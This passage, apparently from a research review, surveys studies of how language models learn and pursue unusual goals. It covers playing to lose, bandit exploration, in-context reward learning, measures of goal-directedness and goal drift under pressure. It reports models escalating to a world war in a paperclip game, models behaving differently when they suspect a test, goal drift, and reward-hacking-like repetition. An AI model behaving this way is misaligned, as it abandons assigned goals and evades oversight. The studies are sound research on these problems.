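Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the models, with an average score of 61.0 over all episodes and an average peak of 80.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 56.1 and 76.2. The top human results had a higher peak than either model, at 84.3, but a lower average, at 53.5. The researchers selected those human results by their peaks, which makes the peaks look better. The top five human results had an average peak of 75.1, slightly below Astra's.

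The models clearly learned from playing. Claude Opus 5's score fell by about 5 points between the early and late episodes when it kept nothing from one episode to the next. Its score rose by 11 points when its prompt included a full record of earlier episodes, and by 21 in a coding harness with file tools. The model wouldn't have needed the record if it had already known the rules from its training text.

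The remaining mistakes include two that a person could easily make. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, an Opus 5 agent saw one combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled the rooms so carelessly that a later guest had nowhere safe to stay.

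Li and colleagues did not pair each game with a version in which hard work earns the promotion. Their results therefore show that current models can learn odd rules about as well as good human players, but not how much the odd rules lower the models' performance.

### Playing for the opposite result

Few experiments seem to change only the aim of a game, though doing so would most directly test whether strange goals hurt performance. Studies in which language models play a familiar game to lose are especially hard to find.

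Playing to lose requires its own strategy, not just bad moves from the normal game. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. With six sticks left, the winning move is to take two and leave four. If taking the last stick loses instead, the right move is to take one and leave five. Taking three also avoids the old winning move, but it fails because the opponent can then take two and leave one. *Restricted developments in partizan misère game theory* (2016), a survey of games in which the last player to move loses, explains that strategies for the normal game usually don't carry over, either as they are or in reverse.

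Świechowski and colleagues' 35 games include "suicide" versions of Connect Four, Othello and two other games, in which players try to lose. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted positions in these versions about as well as in the normal ones. This is to be expected, because a move changes the board in the same way whether players are trying to win or lose.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) addresses the question more directly. Alam showed the final boards of four games, including tic-tac-toe and Reversi, to 14 models that accept images, and asked who had won or lost. Half the questions used the usual rule and half reversed it, so that, for example, three in a row lost. Both halves used the same boards.

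On average, the models answered 67.1% of questions correctly under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. With two players and no draws, guessing would give 50%. One small model, Molmo2-4B, got only 22% right in reversed Reversi, so it must usually have applied the normal rule. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under the reversed rules than under the usual ones.

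Alam then replaced the words for winning and losing with the neutral tags KAP and POM, and asked which player was the KAP. This nearly closed the gap, with 65.4% correct under the usual rules and 63.1% under the reversed ones. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy under the reversed rules dropped back to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning raised all the scores, but the models still did better under the usual rules (85.0%) than under the reversed ones (74.1%) unless the prompt used the neutral tags.

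The models could therefore read the boards and apply the reversed rule at least as well as the normal one. They went wrong when the prompt presented the unusual result as the good one. This fits the weak version of the sceptical view, in which a model has the skill but familiar associations lead it to the wrong answer. It also suggests that giving paperclips a made-up name might not remove the influence of stories if the situation still resembles the ones in those stories.

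The same study gives reason to doubt that training on scored outcomes supplies the skill. When Alam trained two small models on the usual rules, they got worse at the reversed ones, and training on the reversed rules made them worse at the usual ones. This happened even with verifiable rewards, though training them to imitate correct answers did more harm. Training on both sets of rules in two of the games improved results under both sets in the other two. A developer who wants a model to handle unusual aims may therefore have to vary the aims during training as well as the games.

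Judging a finished board is much easier than steering a game towards an unusual result, but testing how models play wouldn't be hard either. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, a program can calculate the best move for winning or for losing, so an experimenter could count how often a model finds that move when it is trying to win, to lose, or to become the KAP. A similar test could use a negotiation in which the buyer's goal is to pay as much as possible.

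Some studies use prompts to assign familiar objectives. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models write programs that play against each other, with a prompt for plain, cooperative or deceptive play. All three prompts include the instruction to maximise the model's own score, so they change only how the model should pursue that goal.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, changed the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors without reversing them. A win with rock earned 4 points to the loser's 0, and any other win earned 3 to 1. Against an opponent who could exploit any pattern, the best strategy was now to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, instead of each move a third of the time.

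Six models from 2024 and early 2025 also played against a simple program that repeated its move after losing, so anyone who beat it once could have kept winning by playing the same move again. People finished about 6 wins ahead of it on average, while the models finished about 6 behind. People may have won without working out the program's rule, because they tend to repeat a winning move anyway.

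### Asking for "1" 49% of the time

Knowing the best mix of moves in rock-paper-scissors helps only a player who can choose moves at random in those proportions. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested this ability with a very simple but unusual objective. They asked a model to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated the request 100 times in separate conversations. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" 45% of the time, it answered "1" in two of the 100 conversations. All eight models behaved in much the same way, almost always answering "0" when the requested probability of "1" was below 50% and "1" when it was above.

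Setting Gemini's temperature to the maximum, which makes its word choice more random, had almost no effect. The models also didn't simply prefer certain answers. When Gemini had to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, it strongly favoured "sun", but it never chose "sun" when the requested share fell to 49%.

The models had no trouble understanding the goal. In one test, five models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to either gene A or gene B. The fragment matched both genes equally well, but 1,000 other fragments had already matched A and 1,500 had matched B. All five models worked out that they should answer A 40% of the time, but then answered B nearly every time.

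This objective also shows a gap in the argument from oracles. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score gives the same answer every time, unless two answers tie. But no single "0" or "1" is right or wrong, because the goal concerns the whole set of answers, and a model in a separate conversation can't see the others. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on problems with one correct answer made the tendency worse, though they didn't test this.

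When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten answers in one conversation, it came much closer to the requested share, apparently because it could compensate for its earlier answers. It and most of the other models compensated too much. At a requested rate of 15%, a random process would produce exactly one "1" in ten answers about 35% of the time, but most models produced exactly one much more often.

Yang and Zhang also mention, without giving data, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right distribution when explicitly asked to write code for it. An agent with a code tool could therefore achieve this goal easily if it realised that its own answers wouldn't be random enough.

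## Learning a goal from numbers alone

An experimenter can give a model only a score after each attempt, without naming the goal. This is the extreme case of an unfamiliar goal because a bare score gives the model no character to imitate and no description of good work, whereas a request for paperclips may evoke stories about paperclip machines. If the scores still rise, the model has either learned something from the numbers or made enough attempts to get lucky.

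In-context reinforcement learning means improving from such scores within one prompt, while the weights stay fixed. The harness keeps a growing list of the model's attempts and their scores, and shows the model this list before each new attempt. (RLVR uses the scores to change the weights instead.)

### Why a good player has to explore

The simplest version is a choice between slot machines, which researchers call a multi-armed bandit. In each round the player picks one option and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. Regret measures how much the player loses by not always picking the best option:

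$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here *μ\** is the average payout of the best option, and *μ* with the subscript *a_t* is the average payout of the option chosen in round *t*.

Suppose option A pays $1 in 60% of rounds and option B pays $1 in 40%. A greedy player tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. If A pays nothing the first time and B pays $1, A's average is 0. B's average will drift down towards 0.4 but can never reach 0, so the player never tries A again. After 100 rounds the player has picked B 99 times, for a regret of 99 × $0.20, or $19.80, and loses another 20 cents on average in each further round.

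This unlucky start happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The player also gets stuck on B if both options fail at first and B then succeeds before A. If the player breaks ties at random, the total chance of never returning to A is at least a quarter.

A better player sometimes tries an option that looks worse, to find out whether it really is. One standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the option with the highest value of

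$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where the first term is the option's average so far, *t* is the number of rounds played and *n_a* is the number of times the player has tried that option. After one try of A and nine of B, A's bonus is 2.15 and B's is 0.72. B's average can't exceed 1, so the player will try A next, whatever B has paid.

Textbooks explain this method at length. Even when a goal has no name, then, a model may have read how to pursue it.

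### Early experiments

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave models 800 puzzles from an earlier ARC test, written as rows of digits. The best model solved 85. When they replaced the digits with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, it still solved about 44, so part of its skill didn't depend on what the symbols meant.

They then treated improvement as another pattern to continue. If a prompt lists attempts with rising scores, the natural continuation is an attempt with an even higher score. With this approach and some live feedback, a model learned to cross a small grid and found a simple way to balance a pole on a moving cart.

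Bandit problems were harder for the models. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In more than 60% of the 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times. Like the greedy player, it gave up on that button early and never went back. With some other prompts, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often, regardless of how often each had paid out.

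Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only with a prompt that hinted that exploring was worthwhile, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the raw list of rounds with each button's average and number of presses. In 3% of 200-round runs with this prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half, compared with 12% when it saw the raw list and 47% for a greedy program. Each prompt had 40 runs, so the gap between 3% and 12% is about four runs. The successful prompt also relied on a harness to do the arithmetic, which is easy with five buttons but much harder when every situation is different.

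Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had more success with classification tasks in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. In one task, a model assigned a bank customer's question to one of 77 categories and was told whether it was right. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%, even though the only correct answers it saw were its own.

The category names gave strong hints, so the researchers also replaced each name with the word "label" and a number. On a task with 150 categories, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 0.8%, about chance, to 27.6%. Without rewards, it didn't improve. This is good evidence that the model learned from the feedback, since it couldn't have known from its training text which number stood for which kind of question.

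The simplest method, which kept every attempt in the prompt, failed. The models learned well only when the harness deleted wrong answers and added some randomness so that they kept trying new labels. This left a list of correct examples, which language models were already known to be good at copying. The harness therefore did part of the learning by filtering the attempts. The feedback was also verbal, either right or wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn from a numerical score.

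### "Reward Is Enough"

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, used numbers and kept the failures. Their loop has four steps:

1. The model receives a description of the task, its earlier attempts with their rewards, and an instruction about what to do with them.
2. It makes a new attempt.
3. A program or another model scores the attempt, or each step of it.
4. The harness adds the attempt and the scores to the prompt, and the loop starts again.

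In one version, the model receives alternating instructions to try something completely different from every earlier attempt and to make an attempt that would earn a higher reward. In the other, the model chooses between the two instructions each time.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played, and a separately prompted copy scored each step from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 was still reachable. In an example from the paper, the player starts with 4, 9, 10 and 13. It adds 9 and 10, then subtracts 13, which leaves 4 and 6. Both steps earn a 3. It then adds 4 and 6 to make 10 and earns a 0. The scores show where it went wrong, since multiplying 4 by 6 would have made 24.

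ScienceWorld, another of the tasks, is a text game with 30 science experiments, and it gives points for completing parts of an experiment. In an experiment on changing the state of water, GPT-4.1 mini earned 66 points for focusing on the water in a toilet but failed the rest of the experiment. On its next attempt, it focused on the toilet water again and failed the rest again.

Song and colleagues compared their loop with three other ways of using repeated attempts. Best-of-N makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. Self-Refine has the model criticise its work in words and revise it. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong, using the reward as a guide.

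| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Rewards, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Rewards, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

The Game of 24 figures count a problem as solved if any of up to 50 attempts was correct. Best-of-N should benefit most from repeated attempts under this measure, but the loop with rewards still solved nearly twice as many problems.

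The model also wrote short four-paragraph passages in which each paragraph had to end with a given sentence unrelated to the others. GPT-4.1 scored each passage for coherence. An automatic judge later preferred the loop's passages to those from Best-of-N 94% of the time and to those from Reflexion 59% of the time.

The paper claims that the loop consistently beat Self-Refine and Reflexion on competition mathematics, but its results are more mixed. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of problems from one contest with the loop, 23% with Reflexion and 17% with Self-Refine. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, Self-Refine beat the loop on another contest, 83% to 80%. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the loop tied with Reflexion on both contests.

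### Does the number do the work?

These gains could have come from the rewards, the repeated attempts, or the description of the task. Song and colleagues tested the first two by removing parts of the loop. Performance dropped when they set every reward to zero, and also when the model could see only its last three attempts. When they asked only for different answers and gave no rewards, the best attempt was clearly worse than with the full loop, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains. Asking only for higher rewards worked about as well as the full loop.

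Setting every reward to zero could also mislead the model, though. It may abandon a good attempt marked "Reward: 0", so some of the drop could come from the false rewards rather than the lack of real ones. Shuffling the real rewards among the attempts would have been a useful further comparison.

All of these tests kept the task description. The model was told to make 24 or write a coherent passage, and the prompt labelled the number as a reward. In both of those tasks, the same model also scored the attempts, which required it to understand the goal. It was therefore using its own judgement to pursue a goal it could describe.

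A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the numerical reward. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write their abstracts. The reward was recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that also appeared in the model's version. Over 200 rounds, the loop reached 0.59, while Self-Refine levelled off at 0.45 and Reflexion at 0.46. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so it probably learned something new from the scores.

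It's less clear what the model learned. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so a model could raise its score by writing longer abstracts packed with likely terms. It would then be optimising the score, but that wouldn't mean it had worked out what the papers said.

Song and colleagues also examined 2,048 of Qwen3-32B's attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each piece of earlier text. While the model read old attempts with randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10, 29% of these heads responded to the reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The reward evidently affects the model's processing, but this doesn't show that the model uses it well.

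### Knowing the best choice and making another

A model can also learn from its rewards which option to pick but still not pick it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three of Google's Gemma 2 models. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only about 65% of the buttons even when they reasoned step by step, and they rarely tried a new one after the first ten rounds. Without reasoning, all three models tried about 25%.

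The researchers then told the largest model to write out the UCB method, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Yang and Zhang's models failed in much the same way when they calculated the right mix of answers but didn't produce it.

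When one button appeared many times in the smallest model's record, the model pressed that button again 96% of the time, regardless of the reward it had given. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from pre-training.

Two remedies worked fairly well. When the harness made the largest model try every button once at the start, the model performed nearly as well as the UCB program, so its main weakness was in gathering information. Reinforcement learning on similar bandits made the smallest model explore more, especially with a bonus for trying new buttons, though it still explored too little. This fits the view that models learn the skill from training on scored outcomes, at least when the training tasks resemble the test.

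These models are small and old. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit? (2025)* gives some evidence about newer ones. In its experiments, models read a finished record and try to pick the best option. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly, especially when the record was long or the options were close, while GPT-5 models did well. So a newer model may no longer need a harness to summarise its history. The task doesn't test whether the model would have gathered the right information itself.

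On Learn2Play Bench, Claude Opus 5 improved at games with hidden rules once it could see its earlier episodes, which suggests that recent models can learn from their earlier attempts. But the goals of those games were not hidden from the model.

### When a pattern displaces the reward

A model can also stop pursuing a goal even when its rewards make the goal clear. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple tasks lasting 100 steps. In one, the model had to keep two randomly fluctuating quantities near their targets, much as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. After each step, the model saw both levels and its reward, which fell when either quantity was too high or too low.

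Both models could usually keep one quantity in balance. With two, they often did well at first and then began to increase one of them without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then added three or four units to the second at almost every step until that quantity was more than 200 above its target. In another run, the model added 10 units, then 15, 20 and 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. The quantity finished nearly 11,000 units above its target.

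In another task, the agent divided up to ten units a step between two goods. Each extra unit of the same good was worth less, so it was better to keep the totals similar. Claude 3.5 Haiku started sensibly, but from the fourth step it shifted one unit at a time from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1. After two more steps at 9 and 1, it moved to 10 and 0 and was still choosing that at step 100, when it had 1,076 of one good and 154 of the other. A hint about balance helped considerably, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still shifted one unit at a time from 5 and 5 to 0 and 10.

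These agents were forfeiting the reward they had been given, though an observer might take them for the runaway maximisers of the paperclip stories. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, which they didn't test. The agents may have imitated their own recent actions, defaulted to assuming that more is always better, or had trouble keeping track of two objectives at once.

Imitation is plausible because the sequences 10, 15, 20, 25 and 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 are among the easiest patterns to continue, and a model trained to predict text has seen them many times. The ability to continue patterns, which Mirchandani and colleagues used to improve a list of attempts, could also have led these agents away from their targets. The agents seem to have followed the pattern in their actions more than the pattern in the rewards.

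The paper mainly gives examples of failures without reporting how often they occurred, and both models are now well out of date. It does show that an agent told its score at every step can still fail to use it when choosing actions.

### Scores with no description

A model that starts with only numbers may be able to work out what they measure. Suppose the panel has 20 unlabelled switches, and a program scores each setting by the number of lamps it lights. If each switch controls one lamp, a model could soon guess the rule and put it into words. It would then be pursuing an ordinary goal and could use what it knows about switches and lamps. Players of ARC-AGI-3 similarly have to work out the goal for themselves.

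Other scores have no such description. If the program gave every setting its own random score, nobody could learn anything about one setting from another, and the best strategy would be to try as many as possible. A fairer test would use a score with some structure but no meaning. For example, each switch could add or subtract a random amount when it is on, and so could each pair of neighbouring switches when both are on. The rule is then a list of 39 numbers that no ordinary concept sums up, but a simple program that flips one switch at a time and keeps any improvement would usually make quick progress.

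The experiments with rewards mostly involve goals that people can describe. Song and colleagues stated theirs in the prompt. Monea and colleagues used meaningless labels, but the labels stood for categories that people had invented. Bandit payouts are arbitrary, but a player with five or ten buttons can try them all and remember the results, so the hard part is exploring rather than finding a good combination.

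An experimenter could give a model and the switch-flipping program the same number of attempts at both panels, with no task description and no label on the score. If the model matched the program on the lamps but did worse than it on the 39 numbers, that would suggest the model has to put a goal into words before it can pursue it well. A model with a code tool might write the switch-flipping program itself, turning an unnamed goal into a familiar programming job.

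## Telling a performed role from real optimisation

A model that runs a paperclip factory well could be optimising, choosing each action because it expects that action to produce more paperclips. Or it could be performing a role, choosing what a factory manager would typically do next. As long as typical management is also the best way to make paperclips, both ways of choosing will lead to the same actions, such as the same orders for wire.

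An experimenter can tell a performed role from real optimisation by changing which action works. Suppose the factory closes tonight and only the paperclips made by then count. An optimiser would spend every remaining dollar on wire this morning, while an agent playing the role of a manager would probably keep some cash in reserve. Everitt and colleagues point out that psychologists similarly distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which depends on whether its outcome is still worth having, from habits, which are fairly insensitive to this.

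### Whether the difference matters

Someone who only wants paperclips has little reason to care whether the model making them is playing a role or really optimising. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On that view, a model that plays a competent paperclip maker in every situation has the goal of making paperclips.

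No test covers every situation, so an agent playing a role and one that is really optimising may behave alike in the tests but differently later. The agent playing a role also takes on the character's other habits, such as a manager's caution with cash. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest that a "true" goal would keep predicting behaviour after circumstances change, while a spurious one happens to fit the situations observed so far.

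Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour is consistent with all three. Goals are even harder to identify when other agents are involved. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

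Their argument is a good reason to distrust any single number for how goal-directed an agent is. It is a weaker objection to comparing two stated goals in a situation where they call for different actions. For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to please its user will both make paperclips until the user asks them to stop, and then only the first will continue.

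### Two ways to score behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent is pursuing a given goal. In a problem where the agent faces the same set of actions *A* at each step, we can write it as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

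Here *π* is the agent's actual behaviour, *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. *π* with the subscript *β* is a model agent that favours actions with a high value under the goal *U*, and *β* sets how strongly. The observer picks the *β* that best predicts the real agent. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is 0.19. If it always does, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for two options.

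Everitt and colleagues instead compare an agent's results with what its own abilities should allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{agent}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the score on the task, and "full use" is the best score that an agent with the same measured skills could get. The measure is 1 for an agent that uses all its skill, even if it does the task badly, and 0 for an agent that does no better than acting at random.

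An invented example shows how the two measures treat theatrical behaviour. On each turn, a factory has either run out of wire or had a machine break, with equal probability. The agent can order wire, repair the machine, or announce that all matter will become paperclips. The right fix yields 90 paperclips and anything else yields none, so choosing at random yields 30 on average. Suppose every agent can say which fix is right when asked separately.

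| Agent | Behaviour | Paperclips per turn | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Right fix 90% of the time, each other action 5% | 81 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Performer | Announcement 80%, each of the two fixes 10% | 9 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| Creature of habit | Always orders wire | 45 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The performer has a higher MEG than the creature of habit because it avoids the useful action fairly predictably. Reliably bad play scores as high as reliably good play, though MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG could be given a minus sign when the agent does worse than random. MEG also depends on the choice of *U*. If the observer measures announcements instead of paperclips, the performer's MEG rises to 0.46. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

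The GD score depends on the separate test of ability. If the creature of habit said "order wire" even when asked about a broken machine, its abilities would allow only 45 paperclips a turn, and its GD would be 1 instead of 0.25 because it would be using all the skill it had.

Everitt and colleagues applied their measure to language models that built towers from up to five blocks. A model could measure a block's height any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Every model took fewer readings per block when it needed the heights for a tower than when its only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that the answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell short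 of its measured ability.

Building a tower is an ordinary goal, so a low GD for paperclips would be hard to interpret without the same model's GD for profit. A high GD would not rule out a performance either, since a model playing a careful builder would also score well. The measure also needs a task that breaks into obvious parts, because otherwise a low score may come from poor planning rather than unused skill.

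### A model in a maze

Looking inside a model can help where behaviour is ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

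The model chose the best move less often as grids got larger and had more walls. The researchers then mirrored, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. A model that had only memorised typical routes would probably have done worse on some of the altered grids.

They also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its few bad moves on these grids were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal only slightly less often with the key present (71% of runs) than without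 it (76%).

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually mean progress in games. If so, this is a mild form of the influence that the sceptical view predicts, since an object from familiar stories draws the model away from its stated goal. But the model still reached the goal in 99% of runs on the grids without a door, so the key mainly slowed the model down and rarely kept it from the goal.

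The researchers next trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. The better probe correctly identified the contents of about 70–75% of squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it recovered walls poorly. The researchers treated the resulting map as the model's beliefs and worked out the best moves on it. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on this map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal sensibly, but based on an inaccurate map.

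Some of those matches would happen by chance, however, and the real grid accounted for more of the model's moves overall (about 87%) than the decoded map (82.5%). Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal put the decoded map ahead, but it also made a match easier.

Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better before the reasoning, though it got all five right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So the model's activity contained at least a rough plan, and reasoning seemed to narrow the model's focus to the next step.

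None of this proves that the maps or plans cause the moves. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced its internal activity in every layer at once with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else.

### Staying with a goal

An optimiser should also keep pursuing its goal when the surrounding text suggests something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. This is the study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. The prompt told an agent to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. One measure of drift was

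$$\text{drift}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

where *φ_b* is the share of the available money that the agent put into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, and *φ_e* is the share under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift of 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling them that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue the other goal for up to 64 rounds as a temporary step, then return to its real one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs. But when pressure followed the longest temporary phase, it failed to sell many of the stocks it had bought earlier. The other three models drifted more as the temporary phase grew longer.

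To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the text the same length. This mostly produced much less drift. Clearing the agent's record but keeping its stocks removed the trend. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings, though most of the statistical links between this drift and the original drift were weak. The agents seem to have been copying their own past behaviour, as the role-play account predicts.

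In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept making its mistakes. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually named the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to pursuing the right goal.

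In a longer test with a temporary goal, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones that GPT-4o mini had bought. Unclear instructions may cause some of this drift. GPT-5-mini struggled when the prompt didn't say whether existing stocks counted, and did well once it said they did.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the standing instructions halfway through a run without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched to low emissions. With only ten runs per condition, the exact ranking of models is uncertain, but the results suggest that a record of someone else's poor work can make a capable agent perform poorly. An agent with a strange goal may be especially vulnerable, since a clumsy start would give it a bad example to follow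 and its training text would contain few good ones.

### Knowing the better move

As with slot machines, models playing strategic games can know the best choice without making it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu had three open models play simple games against an opponent who chose between A and B with fixed but hidden probabilities. They used probes to read each model's estimate of those probabilities and calculated the best reply to it. Playing that reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play.

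The probes might have extracted information that the models couldn't use. But the models also played worse than they could have by acting on the beliefs they stated in words. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent, its choices in these games moved the expected way in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't reliably earn them more points.

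These models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which probably made the gap larger. Still, a model that fails to connect its beliefs to its choices can look just like one that is only playing a part. An observer might make this mistake after seeing a model state the right belief about a paperclip factory and then buy the wrong machine.

In all these experiments, researchers assigned the goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. On each turn of a potion-making game, the player picked one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six recipes. The researchers compared five models with 175 people.

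While learning, people made their chosen potion 40% of the time, and they scored 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people while learning but dropped sharply on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep using it. Molinaro and colleagues call this repetition reward hacking, which seems harsh, since nobody had told the players to learn every recipe. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything. Asking two of the models to act as university students in an experiment barely made their choices more like people's, so a role described in a prompt doesn't always change what a model does.

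### Unwilling, suspicious or unable

A model may do badly because the goal conflicts with the character it learned in training. Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told them to put insured patients first and they were then pressured to treat the sickest first. A model that sorted patients by need out of decency would count as having drifted. Milder preferences can also matter, and Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Arike and colleagues found that emails worked better when they appealed to an agent's wish to help, for example by mentioning pension funds, than when they bluntly demanded a change.

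An experimenter could test for unwillingness by keeping the factory's costs and machines the same and changing only the product, from paperclips to medical syringes to landmines. A model that can't run a factory should do badly with all three, while one that objects to landmines should do badly only with those.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested. The models that chose to start a world war in the paperclip game later said they had known the factory wasn't real. Suspicion could make a model more reckless, because it thinks nothing is at stake, or more careful, because it thinks someone is watching. An experimenter could run the same factory both as an openly described game and with realistic invoices and emails, then compare the results. Telling the model that the factory is real is a weaker control, because that may itself make it suspicious. The experimenter can also check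 the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model doesn't always write down what it suspects.

It also helps to ask the model, in a separate conversation, which action would produce the most. Together, these controls give different patterns for each explanation of a poor result:

| Explanation | With a harmless product | As an openly described game | When asked for the best action |
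|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the skill | Still poor | Still poor | Wrong |
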